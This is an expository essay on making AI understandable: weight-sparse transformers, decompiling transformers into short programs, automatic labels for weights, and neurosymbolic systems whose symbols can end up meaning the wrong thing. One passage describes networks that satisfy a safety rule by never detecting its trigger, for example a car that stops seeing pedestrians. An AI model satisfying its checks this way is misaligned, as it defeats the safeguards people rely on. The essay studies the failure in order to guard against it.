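A third reply divided the system into a model of the world and a set of values. The commenter thought most people could accept an unreadable world model if they could read the values and be confident that they were the right ones. But if the system is supposed to care about people's welfare, its values must point to whatever represents welfare in the world model, and somebody has to check that it really does represent welfare. Byrnes had raised this problem in the earlier discussion, where he worried about a system that marks the wrong things in its world model as desirable. People would still have to find out what a node stands for, which was Wentworth's problem, but they might need to do so only for a few important nodes instead of a billion.

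### Networks with fewer connections

The argument from size assumes that a capable model will be about as messy as it is large. Researchers have tested this on neural networks by trying to make them tidier. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the connection strengths, or weights, to be zero. The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest values in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

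They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, dense models that had learned from the same data and predicted code equally well. This difference can't come from the world, so the method matters too, and 1a3orn was only partly right.

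The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The researchers also worked out how a model predicts whether a list should close with one bracket or two. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in similarly capable dense models.

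The researchers took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes, so an eight-hour day comes to 40 minutes per node, and the one-minute figure in the table above looks too low. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, but they hope to build one at the level of GPT-3.

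Small circuits can also give a false picture of how a model works. Jacob Drori repeated the main results with models trained on simple stories, and reported several problems in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). One of his tasks was to complete sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the right answer is "her". He searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits chose the opposite of the second person's gender, and so failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must have used a different method. The search even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Drori attributed these problems to the search method, not to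 sparse training.

### From 16 million lines to three

A more direct way to compare networks with symbolic models is to turn one into the other. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. The translation behaves exactly like the original if the step that rescales the network's signals can be replaced by a simpler one. The researchers then deleted every part of the program that made little difference and replaced complicated operations with standard ones where they could. They counted the simplified program as a success if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

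One four-layer network had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. The exact translation was 16,201,616 lines long, which would take almost 31 years to read at a minute per line. The simplified program had three lines. It counted how often each character occurred and picked the most frequent one.

The long version is a symbolic model, and it is just as unreadable as the network. This is probably the clearest evidence that being program code doesn't make a model readable. But the long version was long because the translation was clumsy, and the task had a short solution. The experiment can't show how short the best program for a harder task would be.

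The method succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks could handle longer inputs than those they had trained on, and for 9 of 14 artificial languages. It failed for the three tasks and three languages on which networks couldn't do this. Huang and colleagues suspect that no short program exists for the failed cases. They also think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data are so varied, though it might contain short programs for particular jobs.

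### Testing labels that a computer wrote

Byrnes doubted that anyone could automatically name the parts of a very large model. Language models can produce names, but the names may be wrong. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a language model could correctly describe what individual weights do. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a text the network's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe what those places had in common. The description had to be a short piece of code, so that a computer could apply it to any text.

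They scored each description by removing the weight and then restoring it only where the description applied. Suppose the network's prediction error is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight in those places lowers the error to 2.001, the description accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. They also tried restoring the weight everywhere else. If that lowers the error only to 2.009, the other places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.90 here, and the pass mark was 0.75. A description that applied to more than half the text failed automatically, because otherwise the description "every word" would pass.

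| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

In the dense models, nearly all the labels that looked right at first turned out to be wrong or unreliable when the researchers checked them against new text, so they were decorative in Wentworth's sense. The labels that passed were mostly very simple, such as whether the current word is "import" or "from", and they describe when a weight matters but not what it does. The method is far from naming Witten's intuitions, although it can run on tens of thousands of weights without a person looking at each one.

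### Can people guess the right structure?

Wentworth later wrote a dialogue about attempts to train networks to be interpretable, and he was pessimistic about them. He thought the world divides naturally into concepts, and that researchers who choose a structure in advance are guessing at that division. He compared this to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city. When researchers guess wrong, they get a mess, and they can see that they failed but not how to improve. He gave random forests as an example. People could often find some readable structure in one, but they couldn't simply read off what its parts represented, and he thought today's networks posed much the same problem.

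A researcher on the OpenAI paper replied that the evidence rules out the strongest version of this view. The researcher argued that sparsity, though a crude guess about how concepts work, had already produced parts that seem closer to real concepts than ordinary neurons are, and that sparse connections had improved them further. Researchers could keep adding constraints and see which ones help. The results on circuit size and labels support this reply, since both provide a score that can go up or down, which is more than Wentworth's account allows for. But Drori's experiments suggest that a score can improve while the explanation gets worse. He switched to a search method that gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that the original method would have described the model more accurately.

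Another commenter had spent months making a DNA language model more interpretable. They had hoped to find one neuron for each of two well-known DNA patterns, both 22 letters long, but instead found a group of neurons that each responded to a single position in the pattern. The neurons were often easy to interpret afterwards, but the commenter could never have predicted how the model would divide things up.

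It is also unclear how far this extends to more complicated behavior. leogao (2025) presented *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on the Alignment Forum, where Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behavior would be extremely large even if all goes well, and that people might need AI to understand them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

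## Would joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning make AI safer?

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules. Often the network turns raw input, such as a camera image, into symbols such as "pedestrian", and the rules use these symbols to choose an action. People can read the rules, while the network does the part that nobody knows how to write by hand. Advocates think this makes AI more reliable and easier to correct. If Wentworth is right, this approach may have a weak point, because somebody still has to check whether the "pedestrian" symbol actually corresponds to pedestrians.

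### What advocates expect from symbols

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that purely neural systems have limits that matter for safety. People can't easily see how a network reaches a prediction. A network may choose an output that breaks a safety rule, and it often does worse in conditions that differ from its training. Belle and Marcus expect symbols to support the system's reasoning and possibly to help with transparency, guarantees and correctness. They also say large language models reason unreliably, citing studies from 2022 to 2025. Later models have made much of that evidence outdated, but their argument about guarantees doesn't depend on it.

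Belle and Marcus's examples include AlphaProof, in which a language model proposes steps in a mathematical proof and a symbolic program checks them. Symbolic reasoning is easier to apply to proofs than to driving because definitions and axioms fix what the symbols mean, so no network has to match them to objects in images. They acknowledge that networks may learn something other than what their designers intended, and they don't regard neurosymbolic AI as a magic solution.

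*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* describes a way to query a trained network in formal logic and then correct it. A user picks a concept, such as stripes, and collects pictures with and without it. A simple classifier, or linear probe, learns to distinguish the two sets using the activity of the network's units. The probe's output becomes a symbol in a logical language where statements have a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

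The paper's example is a network that classifies photographs. The statement "anything horse-like with stripes is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 across 3,000 images, so the network classified a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, as a zebra. To change this, a user can add the rule that a horse-like, striped animal that isn't black and white is not a zebra. Five rounds of further training raised the rule's truth value from 0.09 to 0.94, and the network no longer classified the quagga as a zebra.

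This is a useful way to correct a network, but the logic only relates the outputs of probes to each other and to the network's answers. If the "stripes" probe had learned to detect high contrast instead of stripes, the 0.98 might have been just as high. As Wentworth's argument implies, someone would have to test the probe on other pictures to find out. The paper mentions that networks can satisfy rules with the wrong concepts and says human involvement should reduce the risk, but it doesn't test this.

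d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, makes a similar case for repeatedly training a network, extracting rules from it, reasoning about them and feeding the results back. He concedes that extracting knowledge from networks as large as language models is daunting and perhaps impossible. He suggests extracting it from small parts of a network during training instead.

### Cars and elephants

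In *Cars and Elephants*, David Krueger (2022) questioned mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. He compared a capable neural network to a working elephant, and a system built from parts people understand to a broken car. He suggested that it may be easier to repair the car than to make the elephant safe to ride. He argued that if people can make sense of a capable AI at all, they should seriously consider building one that makes sense from the start.

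Wentworth replied that his earlier argument applied here too. He compared the supposed car to the one in *The Flintstones*, which moves only because the people inside are running. He thought that researchers don't yet know how to build an engine, and that they study the elephant mainly to learn the principles they would need to build one.

Krueger answered that much interpretability research is about how a network uses its concepts, and that Wentworth's argument doesn't cover this. He added that symbolic methods can enforce useful properties such as modularity, in which a system consists of separate parts with limited connections.

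Wentworth partly accepted the point about research, but he thought modularity is of limited use if nobody knows what the signals passed between modules mean. Designers can't train a network to output certain symbols and assume that these mean what was intended. They have to attach the symbols to the right structures inside the network, and he thought finding those structures requires interpretability. He was "totally on board" with the general plan of using neural networks to ground symbols and then building interpretable logic on top, but he objected to skipping the work of attaching symbols to the right structures.

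Krueger thought people could become confident in a system's symbols without looking inside it, either through a sound theory of how training gives symbols their meaning or through experiments, perhaps combined with interpretability. He granted that this might give less confidence than people would like. In a follow-up, *mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering*, he argued that the main obstacle is people's limited ability to comprehend an explanation of such a complex system, and he saw no reason why reverse engineering would make that easier than engineering would.

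### A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights

Research on reasoning shortcuts provides a test of both positions. A reasoning shortcut is a case where a neurosymbolic system gives right answers while its symbols stand for the wrong things. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Engineers train its network on dashcam pictures labelled with the correct action, but they don't label which pictures contain pedestrians, because labels for individual concepts are expensive. "Pedestrian" and "red light" are therefore latent variables, even though they have names.

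Suppose the network swaps the two concepts. Engineers later put the same network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| On the road | Network's symbols | Car's action | Ambulance's action | What the ambulance should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
| red light only | pedestrian only | stop | stop | go |
| pedestrian only | red light only | stop | go | stop |
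| both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The car acts correctly in all four situations, so its accuracy on actions is 100%. If the situations are equally common, its accuracy on each of the two concepts is only 50%. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, because the network already gets the action right in all of them. The mistake becomes dangerous only when the ambulance drives at a pedestrian. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) also stresses that such errors show up later, in tasks that reuse the concepts.

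Swapping is only one possible shortcut. The car must stop in three of the four situations, and in each of them the network can output any of the three combinations of symbols that make the car stop. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, and 26 of them are wrong. Marconato and colleagues report that shortcuts occur in many neurosymbolic benchmarks, including a driving one, but say it is hard to know how common they are in real applications.

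### When can training settle what the symbols mean?

Marconato and colleagues describe conditions under which shortcuts can't occur. They count all the ways of reassigning the concepts that still give the right answers on the training data. If only the correct assignment remains, a network that fits the data perfectly must have learned the right concepts. This assumes that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. It also assumes that the system can't do equally well by hedging between assignments that give different answers. The usual systems based on probability meet this last condition.

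For example, a network might learn to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both totals right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes every shortcut. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 determines 5, after which 4 + 5 = 9 determines 4, 5 + 3 = 8 determines 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 determines 2.

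The number of shortcuts also depends on the system's design. Suppose a system sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and has to decide whether they differ. If one network reads both images together, 16 ways of mapping the images to digits give the right answers, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the same network reads each image separately, only one shortcut remains, in which it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 but still answers correctly. This partly supports Krueger's point about modularity, because a modular design can rule out most of the wrong meanings, though in this case not all of them.

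Suppose a system reads each image separately with the same network. Training it on answers can also teach it the digits if showing it the same digit every time would give a different answer for each digit. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on have different sums. Deciding whether two digits differ does not, because the answer is "no" for both two 0s and two 1s.

The theory also gives a bound on the errors. With *k* images per example, as the answer error becomes small,

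concept error ≤ constant × (answer error)^(1/*k*).

If we ignore the constant, a 1% error in the answers allows a 10% error in the digits when there are two images, and about 32% when there are four. Suppose the network misreads one 7 in ten as a 1, independently each time. It then misreads both images in only one in a hundred pairs of 7s, so a network that misreads digits fairly often can still make few errors of this kind in the sums.

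These results support Krueger's view that a theory of training can justify confidence in symbols without anyone looking inside the network. But the conditions are demanding, and the car's rule doesn't meet them. Small changes to a task can also matter. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, consider a system that is given images of three digits and only the rule that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) identifies other risky structures, such as separate groups of rules that let a network swap concepts within each group.

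### What the remedies cost

Engineers can estimate how many shortcuts a task allows before they train anything. Removing the shortcuts is usually harder:

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | People mark the pedestrians and red lights in training pictures | Expensive, and in the worst case people must label every combination of concepts |
| Label a few typical examples | The network compares new images with these examples | Works only if each concept forms a distinct group |
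| Add rules | If a light can't be red and green at once, a pedestrian beside a green light can't count as a red light | Needs expertise, and some tasks have no rule to add |
| Add a second task | The concepts have to give right answers in both | Needs more labels, and the wrong task may not help |
| Make the network reconstruct its input | It can't merge different digits into one | Doesn't prevent swaps, and is hard with street scenes |
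| Process objects separately | The network can't mix up concepts from different objects | Someone has to separate the objects first |

Adding a second task can still leave shortcuts in place. Marconato and colleagues suggest having the network multiply the digits as well as add them, and say this removes all the shortcuts from the example with two sums. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 would still get both the sums and products right, because the order of the digits doesn't affect either.

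Labeling a few examples seems to be the best option for the effort it takes. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labeled image per digit to determine which assignment is correct. Pedestrians vary much more than handwritten digits, so one labeled image of a pedestrian may not be enough for a self-driving car. Language and vision models can also supply labels with little human effort, but they sometimes get even basic concepts wrong.

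When engineers can't remove a shortcut, they may still be able to detect it. One method trains 5 to 10 networks in a way that favors different shortcuts. If some networks mistake pedestrians for red lights and others mistake red lights for pedestrians, their disagreement shows that these symbols are unreliable. People can then label the concepts that need it most. This is the kind of experiment Krueger had in mind, and it doesn't require looking inside the networks. But the most reliable remedies still involve comparing symbols with known examples, much as Wentworth would check a tree neuron against pictures of oaks and lamp posts.

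### HOUDINI and Sutra

In 2025 a LessWrong user asked why people working on AI safety pay so little attention to neurosymbolic systems, and gave HOUDINI as an example. HOUDINI searches for programs that connect small neural networks with standard operations such as "map", which applies the same function to every item in a list, and "fold", which combines the items one after another. A program could use "map" to read a list of handwritten digits and "fold" to add them up. HOUDINI trains the networks in the program and keeps them in a growing library for later tasks. The user hoped people would understand a solution from how its functions fit together, and suggested using mechanistic interpretability on the networks themselves.

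One reply said that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning, but called the lack of research a big mistake. Another asked how a safer method would influence the leading companies, which are under great pressure to continue as they are. It suggested showing that the method works and causes only modest delays, then persuading the companies to adopt it.

The research on shortcuts suggests that whether HOUDINI's networks learn the right meanings for digits depends partly on the task. Because "map" uses the same network for every digit, a program that adds digits has the structure that lets training settle their meanings. A program that decides whether two digits differ has the same structure, but its network could still learn to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Both programs are readable, but reading the one that compares digits wouldn't reveal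 the mistake. Reusing its network in a new task could then cause the same problem as in the ambulance example.

The developer of Sutra, a programming language proposed in 2026, tried to avoid Wentworth's objection by not relying on names. A Sutra program compiles into the kind of calculation a small neural network performs, so training can adjust it. The developer then writes the adjusted numbers back into the program and checks that it compiles into a network that behaves like the trained one, apart from tiny rounding errors. So far this works for particular cases, but there is no general method.

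The rules that d'Avila Garcez wants to extract only approximate a network, so a proof about the rules may not apply to the network itself. Sutra could solve this problem, because a proof about a program that exactly matches the network would apply to both. But the check for a match ignores names, so it can't detect wrong ones. If training swapped the concepts in a car's Sutra program, the program would still match the network exactly, but the part named "pedestrian" would detect red lights. The developer accepts this and claims only to describe the process a network carries out, not what its parts represent. An exact program may also be far too long to read, as the 16-million-line translation of a small transformer was.

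### What does a safety proof guarantee?

Marra and colleagues discuss shielding, in which a separate program checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks or changes any that would break a formal rule. Training a network with penalties only encourages it to follow a rule, whereas a shield can enforce the rule every time. They point out that this guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment, and that it covers what the user wanted only if the symbols keep their intended meaning.

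The car shows how much depends on this. Suppose engineers prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is on. It can then fail to stop for a real pedestrian only if the symbol is off, so

P(fails to stop, given a pedestrian) ≤ P(symbol is off, given a pedestrian).

If the network misses one pedestrian in a thousand, the car fails to stop for at most one in a thousand. If the network has swapped the concepts of pedestrian and red light, the pedestrian symbol is off whenever there is a pedestrian and no red light. The proof is still correct in those situations, but its upper limit on the failure rate is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

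A network can satisfy a rule by getting worse at perception. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes networks that satisfy a rule like "if P, then Q" by never outputting P. For example, a car that never detects pedestrians would never break the rule to stop when it detects one. Networks are most likely to do this when rules provide most of the training signal and there are few labeled examples. In the quagga experiment, the network could have satisfied the new rule by no longer detecting stripes, but the researchers found that it still detected them.

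The proof about the car doesn't cover how often the network misses pedestrians. Engineers have to estimate that by testing the network on labeled pictures, and the estimate may not hold in fog or in another country. Marra and colleagues suggest giving probabilities instead of certainties, or limiting a guarantee to stated operating conditions.

Some symbols avoid most of this difficulty. Marra and colleagues mention protein design, where a system may have to design a protein with a certain number of each amino acid. A program can count these directly in the proposed sequence, so a proof about the count applies to the actual sequence, though it doesn't show that the protein will work in the body. A speed limit for a car is nearly as simple, because the car has a speedometer, but no instrument measures whether something is a pedestrian as directly.
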